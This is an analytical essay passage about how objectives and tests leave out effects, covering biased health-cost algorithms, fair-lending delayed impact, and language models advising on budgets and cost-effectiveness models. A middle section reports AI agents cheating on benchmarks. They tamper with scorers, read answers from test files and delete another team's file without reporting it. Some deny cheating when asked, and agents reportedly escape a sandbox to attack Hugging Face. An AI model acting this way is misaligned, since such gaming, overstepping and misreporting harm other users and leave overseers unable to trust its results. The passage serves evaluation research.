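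The obvious tests would have missed this bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would have revealed no bias. Comparing the patients selected with the patient population would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, which looks generous but was too low given how ill they were.

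Doctors are also badly placed to notice such errors, because they see one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

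Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models to see what would happen if the software predicted something else. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. They then worked with the software's maker on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the audit covered one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The size of the gap probably varies, but the same problem will arise wherever software predicts spending and equally ill people receive unequal care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a later tool that makes the problem easier to find. It compares outcomes an algorithm could predict, including total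 costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and needed only 1,024 patients' records to identify the least biased one.

### Equal lending rates that lower credit scores

A test can measure the right people but stop too early to capture later effects on them. Developers who check a lending system for fairness usually compare its decisions across groups on the day it makes them. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how those decisions later affect borrowers' credit scores.

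In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after a default. If ρ is the probability of repayment, the expected change from getting a loan is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive when ρ is above 2/3. The bank is harder to satisfy. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, it breaks even at ρ = 0.8. A bank that wants only profit therefore refuses people whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, although a loan would raise their scores on average. A fairness rule that extends lending to those people helps them, but one that reaches much further does harm.

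One common rule, demographic parity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. In an illustrative example, a small group of 100 people contains 20 good risks, and a large group of 400 contains 240. Good risks repay 96% of the time, and the rest, the poor risks, repay 40% of the time. On average, a loan raises a good risk's score by 66 points and lowers a poor risk's by 60. The bank earns 1 unit from each repayment and loses 4 on each default.

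| Bank's rule | Loans, small group | Loans, large group | Bank's profit | Average score change, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 of 100 | 240 of 400 | 208 | +13.2 |
| Highest profit with equal lending rates | 60 of 100 | 240 of 400 | 128 | −10.8 |

The second rule perfectly passes a test of equal lending on the day of the decision, but it later leaves the small group worse off than it would have been with no loans. The bank could have equalised the rates at 20%, but its profit would have been only 80. It prefers making 40 bad loans in the small group to refusing 160 good ones in the large group.

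If each default loses the bank 10 instead of 4, bad loans become too expensive, so the bank lends to 20% of each group. The small group's scores then rise by 13.2 points, just as they would without the rule. The rule's only effect is to reduce the large group's average gain from 39.6 points to 13.2.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Lending to each group at the same rate lowered the Black group's average score when the loss from a default was 4 times the profit from a repaid loan, but not when it was 10 times the profit. Another rule, equality of opportunity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. This rule didn't lower the Black group's average score in either case, but Liu and colleagues prove that it can do so in other populations. It can also lead a bank to lend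 less to a disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit.

These results don't show that fairness rules usually backfire. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. The main analysis also assumes the bank's scores are correct. If the bank underestimates how many people in a group would repay, more of those it refuses would benefit from a loan, and equal lending rates are less likely to do harm.

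Evaluators who do wait for later results can still measure the wrong thing. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the lending model to applicants who reapply after their scores have changed. Under some conditions, a fairer rule also benefits the bank, because people just below the bank's cut-off who get a loan and repay it return as safer customers. But if the bank is judged on the accuracy of its decisions, its results can also improve because borrowers become less likely to repay. For an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, either decision is wrong half the time. If that person gets a loan, defaults and drops to a 20% chance, refusing the next application is right 80% of the time.

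A fairness measure for lending can go wrong in the same way. If it counts only refusals of people who would have repaid, its score improves when refused applicants become less able to repay, because refusing them no longer counts as a mistake.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes accounting for later effects during training. Its algorithm searches for the most accurate model that keeps measures of delayed harm below a set limit. This is a sensible fix when a lender has records of what happened to people after earlier decisions.

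### Finishing the task and behaving well

An AI system can also get a good result while behaving dangerously. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has four injury crashes in 10 million miles, or 0.4 per million. The rate is the same whether its cars drove into roads closed for construction twice or two hundred times, as long as nobody was hurt in those incidents. The injury-crash rate is important, but it doesn't show whether a fleet had few injuries because it drove carefully or because it was lucky.

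Measuring only whether a language-model agent completes its task can also leave its effects on others uncounted. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. Judged only by the space it freed, the agent succeeded, but it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

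That scenario comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
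|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide enough that small differences in the table mean little. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. The ranking also depends on which conduct the test counts. For example, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads.

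A cheating rate is incomplete without a success rate, because an agent that does nothing never cheats. The next table shows three hypothetical agents with 100 runs each.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Passed by cheating | Passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Q | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 5 |

P is best by success, R by conduct, and Q by the number of tasks it completed honestly, which is what most users want.

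Pass rates can greatly overstate how many tasks AI models solve without cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test system's files. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. With that much inflation, a model that passes 50% of the tasks has solved only 10% honestly, fewer than a model that passes 30% without cheating.

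The problem also affects estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. The *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) from METR, an independent evaluator, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

Evaluators disagree about the best way to detect cheating, and each method misses something. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model as a monitor to read the agents' reasoning and actions. All five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. If it catches 80% of cases, a measured rate of 20% means a true rate of 25%. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program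 can detect when an agent takes one, without relying on a judge. This is more reliable for the planted shortcuts but can't measure how often agents take other ones.

Cheating is also only part of what can go wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about AI agents, of which 17.2% involve destructive actions and 6.0% involve reward hacking. The complaints are unverified, a language model sorted them, and about 41% describe no real damage, so they are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave, though better evidence of what a cheating test might omit.

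AI systems can even harm people outside the test. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. A count of completed tasks would not include the damage to Hugging Face.

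### Why the test should count more than the objective

A test that counts more effects is often easier to build than an objective that does. An objective needs a weight for every effect, but a test can report success, cheating and damage to other people's files separately and leave readers to weigh them. A test can also use measurements that are too slow or expensive for training. For example, a hospital may not be able to examine every patient whose records train an algorithm, but it can examine a few hundred to check whether patients with equal scores are equally ill.

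The best effects to add to a test are those the designers care about but left out of the objective because they were hard to measure, such as illness in the hospital's case or a borrower's later credit score. Evaluators should also record effects that a designer excluded on principle, since a system can still cause them by accident. The path-specific recommender had no incentive to change its users' preferences, but only a test that measured those preferences could show that they were still drifting.

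The main objection to a wider test is that it stops being independent once developers train on it. An agent then has a reason to avoid whatever the test counts, and may switch to behaviour the test doesn't count. Kouremetis saw a mild version of this shift without any training. Stricter prompts, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

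Gray Swan publishes its results but not its test scenarios, to keep the scenarios out of training data. This helps, but developers can still overfit to a private test by using its results to choose between models. If 20 versions of a model all cheat in 8% of runs, and each is tested on 125 independent runs, the lowest measured rate will average about 3.8% by chance alone. A developer who released that version and quoted its score would, on average, report about half the true rate, even without training on any of the scenarios.

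Developers can still use useful measurements in training. The maker of the health software was right to start predicting illness, and patients would have gained nothing if it had saved that measure for audits. But once a measure is part of the objective, evaluators can no longer use it to find what the objective leaves out, so they need to keep some other measure out of training. For the health software, that could be whether the people it selects get better and whether those it passes over end up in hospital.

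## AI systems that advise on policy

When an AI system only advises a government, an official can still notice that the advice leaves something out, but this is harder when the omission happened several steps earlier. Suppose a health minister asks about a flu vaccination programme for people over 80. It costs £10 million, prevents £4 million of hospital care and gains 300 QALYs, so its net cost is £20,000 per QALY. The people it saves go on to use £3 million of care for other illnesses, and counting that care raises the figure to £30,000. The £3 million can be left out at any of five stages.

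| Stage | How the £3 million can drop out |
|---|---|
| User's question | The minister asks only about costs this winter |
| Template or guideline | The system follows NICE's manual, which excludes unrelated costs |
| Training data | Most published analyses omit these costs, so the system rarely suggests them |
| Simulator | The model tracks flu and death but no other illness |
| Reported summary | The £3 million appears in an appendix, and the summary gives only £20,000 |

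In the notation V(a), each of the five stages has its own switch for an effect, and the minister sees the effect only if all five are on. Fixing one stage may therefore achieve nothing. For example, a minister who asks about all later costs will still get a figure of £20,000 if the simulator does not model other illnesses.

### Dividing a social budget

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four language models to divide a national social budget among 12 areas, including pensions, health and housing. Each model produced six budgets for Spain and six for Germany, 48 in total. The prompts gave the size of the budget and described the country's main problems.

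| Share given to pensions and older people | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| Average of all four models, including Grok-4 | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| Approximate actual share | 40–45% | 40–45% |

The models gave pensions about a third of their actual share, and housing about four times its actual share of 2%. The researchers tested the models in April 2026, but GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the newest, Grok-4, from July 2025, so the results may not hold for current systems.

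The comparison also exaggerates the gap. The actual shares cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, but the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment. If a model spent a quarter of the money on areas outside the official list and otherwise copied current priorities exactly, it would give pensions about 32%. The Spanish average would still be less than half of that.

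Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models favour housing and jobs because these topics come up so often in the training data. This is plausible, and Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, similarly warn that whatever is absent from the training data is largely absent from the output. But the prompts mentioned Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, and Germany's housing shortages, which alone might explain the result. Repeating the experiment without those sentences would help separate the two explanations.

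A budget can depart from current spending without being wrong. Existing budgets reflect old promises and political bargains, and a country may well spend too little on housing. To show that 15.3% is wrong, a critic would have to say what the budget is for and show that another division would serve that purpose better.

The models draw up their budgets from scratch, so they don't count what people would lose in the change from current spending. Cutting pensions from 42.5% to 15.3% of Spain's $390 billion budget would take away about $106 billion a year, much of it from people who have already retired and can't go back and save more.

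The answers also varied a lot. Across runs of the same prompt, DeepSeek gave health between 7% and 24% of the Spanish budget, a difference of $66 billion. The study reports significance test values that are impossible with six runs per model, so the raw figures are a better guide.

Human review may not catch a skewed budget. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically biased model. The participants moved towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their own politics.

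### How models weigh and predict effects

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, measured how much weight language models give to different policy outcomes. He asked GPT-4o-mini to score economic policies from 0 to 100, given forecasts for seven outcomes, each with two possible values. With five types of policy, this made 640 scenarios, and he ran each 100 times.

High unemployment lowered the score most, by 15.9 points, followed by environmental harm at 14.5. Faster growth raised it by only 2.9 points. Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left. However, some forecasts varied much more than others, as this table shows for four of them.

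| Forecast | The two values | Change in score | Change per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality (Gini index, 0 to 100) | Up 2 or down 2 | −14.3 | −3.6 |
| Inflation | 5% or about 2% | −7.1 | −2.4 |
| Growth | 2 or 0.5 points faster | +2.9 | +2.0 |
| Public debt | 90% or under 60% of GDP | −9.0 | −0.3 or less |

A percentage point of growth counts almost as much as a percentage point of inflation. Growth seems unimportant partly because even the worse growth forecast was favorable. The weight on unemployment is better supported. When Chupilkin gave the fiscal stimulus scenarios to four other models, unemployment had the largest effect on each, ranging from 12 to 42 points.

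This experiment tests how a model weighs effects, not which effects it would consider on its own, because every scenario lists all seven. It can't show whether a model would have mentioned environmental harm if the scenario had left it out. To test that, a researcher could describe only the policy and record which effects the model mentions.

An adviser can also count the right effects but predict them wrongly. Some policies do the opposite of what people expect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured. In one case, more parents came late to daycare centres after the centres introduced fines for late pickup.

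The models answered 79.6% of 8,000 questions correctly, with scores ranging from 67.6% for GPT-4.1 to 96.3% for GPT-5.2. When they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were right 69% of the time for counter-intuitive effects and 68% for obvious ones. Counter-intuitive effects were therefore no harder overall, despite the paper's title. A prompt to reason step by step raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for counter-intuitive effects and 27 for obvious ones. The models still did very poorly on some cases, such as the daycare fines, which they got right only 39% of the time.

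The wording of the prompt mattered more. Accuracy on the same three-way questions was 72% with a plain question, 53% when the prompt described the model as an experienced econometrician, and 34% when the prompt included a made-up claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. A minister whose question includes a mistaken belief may therefore receive advice that repeats it.

Official documents are a poor standard for testing whether advice is complete. Lucau and Voicu (*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, 2026) had six models write justifications for 15 Romanian law proposals and used a language model to grade them against the official memoranda. The best three averaged more than 4.6 out of 5. They did well on routine laws, such as those adopting EU directives, but invented plausible reasons for unusual ones. The grades measured how closely each justification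 matched the official one, so a model would not have scored higher for pointing out a real drawback that the memorandum left out.

### Language models that rebuild cost-effectiveness models

Cost-effectiveness analysis usually relies on a computer model that follows simulated patients through stages of illness and adds up their costs and QALYs. Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling*, gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for two published models, one of lung cancer and one of kidney cancer, and had it program each one 15 times. It made no errors in 14 of the lung cancer versions and, after a person had simplified one calculation, in nine of the kidney cancer versions. The error-free programs came within 1% of the published cost-effectiveness ratios.

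Newer systems can work directly from a published article. Hirst and Yakob, in *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools*, gave two articles to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For pain treatments, Claude came within about 0.1% of the published costs, while GPT-5.5 underestimated them by 10% to 18% because it misread how long patients took the drugs. On a harder cancer model, which they built in three different ways, Claude's estimates of the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained were 98% to 106% of the published figure, and GPT-5.5's were 83% to 104%.

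Two studies of GPT-4 found more basic failures. In *Exploring The Feasibility Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Replicating Health Economic Models*, Samur, Langer and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to replicate a model of a bowel disease. GPT-4 extracted costs and quality weights well, but misread the stages of illness and the chances of moving between them. In *Exploring LLMs in the Conceptual and Functional Construction of Health Economic Models*, Veljanoska and Szende asked ChatGPT-4 to design an Alzheimer's model. The model's structure was sensible, but the spreadsheet contained no formulas and some cost estimates were twice the reference values.

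An AI-built copy of a model can also run correctly but give different numbers from the original. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) describes using AI to rebuild a NICE model of medicines that cause dependence. The new version reached the same conclusion as the original, and a line-by-line check found only three errors in 1,500 lines of code. But total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% with one Claude model and by 37% with another. The company that built the tool attributed most of the difference to assumptions, not coding errors. In a separate project, an AI-built copy of an American model gave a figure of $360,000 per QALY for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, compared with $236,000 in the original.

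Even much smaller differences can change a decision, because the ratio depends on the gap between two totals. Suppose an old treatment costs £20,000 and brings 5 QALYs, and a new one costs £26,000 and brings 5.25. The new treatment costs £6,000 more for 0.25 more QALYs, a ratio of £24,000 per QALY. If the rebuilt model overstates the new treatment's total cost by 10% and gets the other figures right, the ratio becomes £34,400.

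### Did anyone check which costs were included?

These studies measured how well AI systems copied a model or found its inputs. A perfect copy leaves out the same consequences as the original. In Reason and colleagues' study, people specified the cost categories, which covered drugs, managing the cancer and end-of-life care. Neither model included care for other illnesses, although the kidney cancer model followed patients for up to 40 years.

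In other studies, too, people set the boundary before the AI began work. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation*, Ganna, Wang and colleagues asked three language models to find inputs that the researchers had already chosen. In *The Artificial Intelligence Era in Health Economic Modeling*, Poole, Turner and Carlton built one model with AI and one without, but made both follow NICE's standard rules, which exclude unrelated costs.

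No study seems to have tested whether an AI system includes unrelated costs when a treatment prolongs life, or warns that they are missing. Researchers could test this cheaply by describing the earlier treatments A and B, where A adds two years of life and B improves the years patients already have. They would give the yearly cost of other care without saying which costs to count. The system would rank B first if it counted that care and A first if it did not.

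Automatic checks might not catch the omission either. In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, Ribes, Szende and colleagues planted 72 errors in a cancer model with about 91,000 formula cells. Claude Opus 4.8 found 58 when each copy contained a single error, but only 33 when one copy contained all of them. The 14 it missed in the single-error copies were all valid formulas that gave believable numbers. The planted errors included wrong units and faulty logic, but the study doesn't list omitted costs among them. A missing cost may be even harder to find, since there may be no cell to inspect.

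Adjusting a model until its results look right can hide an omission. In *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5 to rebuild a published model of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The first version didn't reproduce the published results. The original article had not fully reported three inputs, including the drug's price and patients' background risk of death, and the results matched once ChatGPT had chosen plausible values for all three. Three of the four researchers work for the drug company Viatris.

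Suppose the original total was £5,000, made up of £2,000 for the drug and £3,000 for other care. If the copy leaves out £500 of other care, setting the drug's cost at £2,500 restores the total. If someone then enters the drug's true price, the copy's total will be £500 too low.

Modellers often have good reason to fit their inputs this way. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), which uses language models to do the fitting, explains that modellers adjust uncertain inputs until the results match observed targets, such as deaths by age group. This can correct a wrong death rate, but it can't reveal a cost that the model leaves out.

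### Optimisers that design policy

Some AI systems search for a policy instead of evaluating one that people have proposed. The best-known example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues described in *Science Advances* in 2022. In their simulation, workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Each worker learns to maximise its own well-being, which rises with income and falls with effort. A planner sets the tax rates, divides the revenue equally among the workers and learns which rates produce the highest social welfare.

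One of the study's formulas for social welfare was

equality × productivity

where productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An earlier version of the study, from 2020, reported that the planner's taxes improved this product by 16% over a well-known formula from tax economics.

Here are three invented tax plans for the same workers.

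| Tax plan | Total income | Equality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| High | 80 | 0.6 | 48 |
| Very high | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |

Maximising the product of total income and equality leads to high taxes. Maximising total income alone leads to low taxes, and maximising equality alone leads to very high ones. The optimiser can find the best tax for a given formula, but which tax is best depends on the formula chosen. The product also leaves out effort, so a plan that made everyone work twice as long for 10% more income would score higher. The study's other formula did count effort, because it added up the workers' well-being, with extra weight for poorer workers.

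In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues later replaced the simulated workers with language models and gave them incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. More realistic workers might improve the predictions, but people still have to decide what the planner should maximise.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, show how much that decision matters. They searched for sets of measures against three harms that AI could do through the media, including political manipulation. For that harm alone, 31 possible measures give just over two billion combinations. Their score for a set of measures is

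α × harm reduced − β × cost + γ × public support

and they repeated the search with different weights.

| What the score counts | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and support, equally weighted | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and support | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Counting only harm produced 11 measures instead of three but barely reduced harm any further. One of the harm-only sets had 12 measures, including four that the researchers considered unworkable, such as a law against using AI to misrepresent facts. But the search automatically rejected unworkable measures whenever it counted cost, so their absence from the other sets doesn't show that the cost weight removed them.

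The formula also favours short lists, because it adds up the costs of all the measures but averages their public support. A second measure always adds to the cost but raises the average support only if it is more popular than the first. The estimates of harm are also uncertain. One language model rewrote short stories about each harm as if the measures were in force, and another rated how severe the harm seemed in the new versions. Its ratings correlated well with people's, at 0.79, but neither set of ratings was based on observed effects of the measures. Barnett and colleagues present their method as a way to choose policies for further study, which is a reasonable use for it.

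### How governments use these tools

NICE reported in October 2025 that, as far as it knew, no company had sent it an AI-built model, although it expected this to change. It suggested a mock appraisal in which AI would help either prepare or criticise a company's evidence. It had also tried using AI to check an asthma model of its own. The model passed the same 12 of 14 tests whether OpenAI's o4-mini or a human economist checked it. The results differed on one test because the economist had set it up wrongly, and the last test didn't apply. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations.

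An AI system that follows official guidance will adopt that guidance's choice of which consequences to count, even when the choice is disputed. In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency argued that its earlier estimates were more precise than the science supported, and said it would still estimate the emissions themselves. Critics objected that the agency still put a dollar value on companies' costs, so the comparison would favour weaker rules.

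An AI system that advises on policy should report an uncertain benefit as a range rather than leave it out. Suppose a rule costs companies $200 million a year and prevents between 50 and 150 deaths. At an illustrative $10 million per death, the benefit is between $500 million and $1.5 billion, so the rule is worth its cost anywhere in that range. A system that counted only effects with an official dollar value would leave out the prevented deaths and recommend dropping the rule. The uncertainty would matter if the rule might prevent as few as five deaths, because the benefit could then be only $50 million, which is less than the cost.

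### Listing what is in and what is out

The second US expert panel on cost-effectiveness, which recommended counting unrelated medical costs, also asked analysts to publish an "impact inventory", a table that lists a decision's possible effects and marks which ones each analysis counts. It wanted them to report results from the perspectives of both the health sector and society. A short inventory for the flu vaccination programme might look like this.

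| Effect | Health service | Society | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health gained | In | In | 300 QALYs |
| Vaccines and staff | In | In | £10 million |
| Hospital care avoided | In | In | −£4 million |
| Later care for other illnesses | In | In | £3 million |
| Relatives' unpaid care | Out | In | Not estimated |
| Survivors' food and housing | Out | In | Not estimated |
| State pensions | Out | Out, as a transfer | Needed for the budget forecast |

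"Not estimated" is meant to stop an AI system or a hurried official from treating a blank as zero. An adviser should fill in the first three columns before calculating any results, so that nobody can choose the boundary to suit the answer. The summary should give the result from each perspective. In some cases, NICE already asks for a second result, which leaves out the cost of expensive background care, for its committees to consider.

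In *ELEVATE-GenAI*, Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting checklist for health economists who use language models. In one part, researchers check whether the output covers everything the task requires, including all relevant outcomes and perspectives. This is the right thing to check, and an inventory would help researchers do it.

Language models can do some of the checking. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* describes using them to compare economic evaluations with CHEERS, a standard reporting checklist. But a study described as taking society's perspective can still leave out relatives' unpaid care, so a reviewer also has to compare the stated perspective with the costs in the economic model.

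### Does the recommendation change when the boundary moves?

An inventory shows what an analysis leaves out, but not whether the omission affects the decision. A boundary-change test does this in four steps:

1. List the options, forecast all their known effects and keep those forecasts fixed.
2. Choose the boundaries to compare before calculating any scores.
3. Score the options under each boundary. If the system searches for its own options, repeat the whole search each time, because a different boundary may lead it to a plan it hadn't considered.
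4. Report every change in the recommendation, the switch that caused it and the weight at which it happens.

Counting the £3 million of later care for the flu programme changes the recommendation if the threshold is £25,000 per QALY, but not if it is £35,000.

Suppose the Czech government asks whether to fund a programme that would cut smoking by 1% and cost CZK 20 million a year. As a rough forecast, assume that in the long run the programme reduces every item in the published Czech tobacco balance by 1%.

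| What the score counts | Programme's net yearly benefit, CZK million | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| State budget | −78 | Reject |
| State budget without savings from early death | −66 | Reject |
| Resources only, with no taxes or other transfers | +96 | Fund |
| State budget plus CZK 100,000 for each year of life | +37 | Fund |

The recommendation to leave smokers alone doesn't change if the analysis leaves out the savings from early death, but it does if the analysis leaves out all transfers. It also changes if the analysis counts lost years of life alongside the state budget and values each year at more than about CZK 68,000. A minister can debate that figure much more easily than an unexplained recommendation.

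Researchers can test a language model by giving it the same forecasts every time and varying only the sentence that specifies which consequences to count. They should also omit that sentence in some runs to find out which consequences the model counts by default. Each version needs perhaps 20 runs, because answers vary. If the model recommends funding in 14 of 20 runs with one version and 11 of 20 with another, the difference could easily be chance.

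A reliable adviser would match the recommendations in the table and give the same forecast of the state budget throughout. If a minister asked only about the budget, the adviser would answer and add that the figure leaves out the years of life that smokers lose.

The test can't decide which boundary is right. The programme comes out ahead in two of the four rows, but that tie is meaningless because an analyst could break it by adding another version of either account. The test also can't correct a bad forecast. All four rows use the same estimates of medical costs, and researchers still disagree about whether smokers need more care over their lifetimes than non-smokers. The table also omits the work that sick smokers miss and any pleasure they get from smoking. A recommendation could therefore hold under every boundary tested and still be wrong because of an omitted effect.
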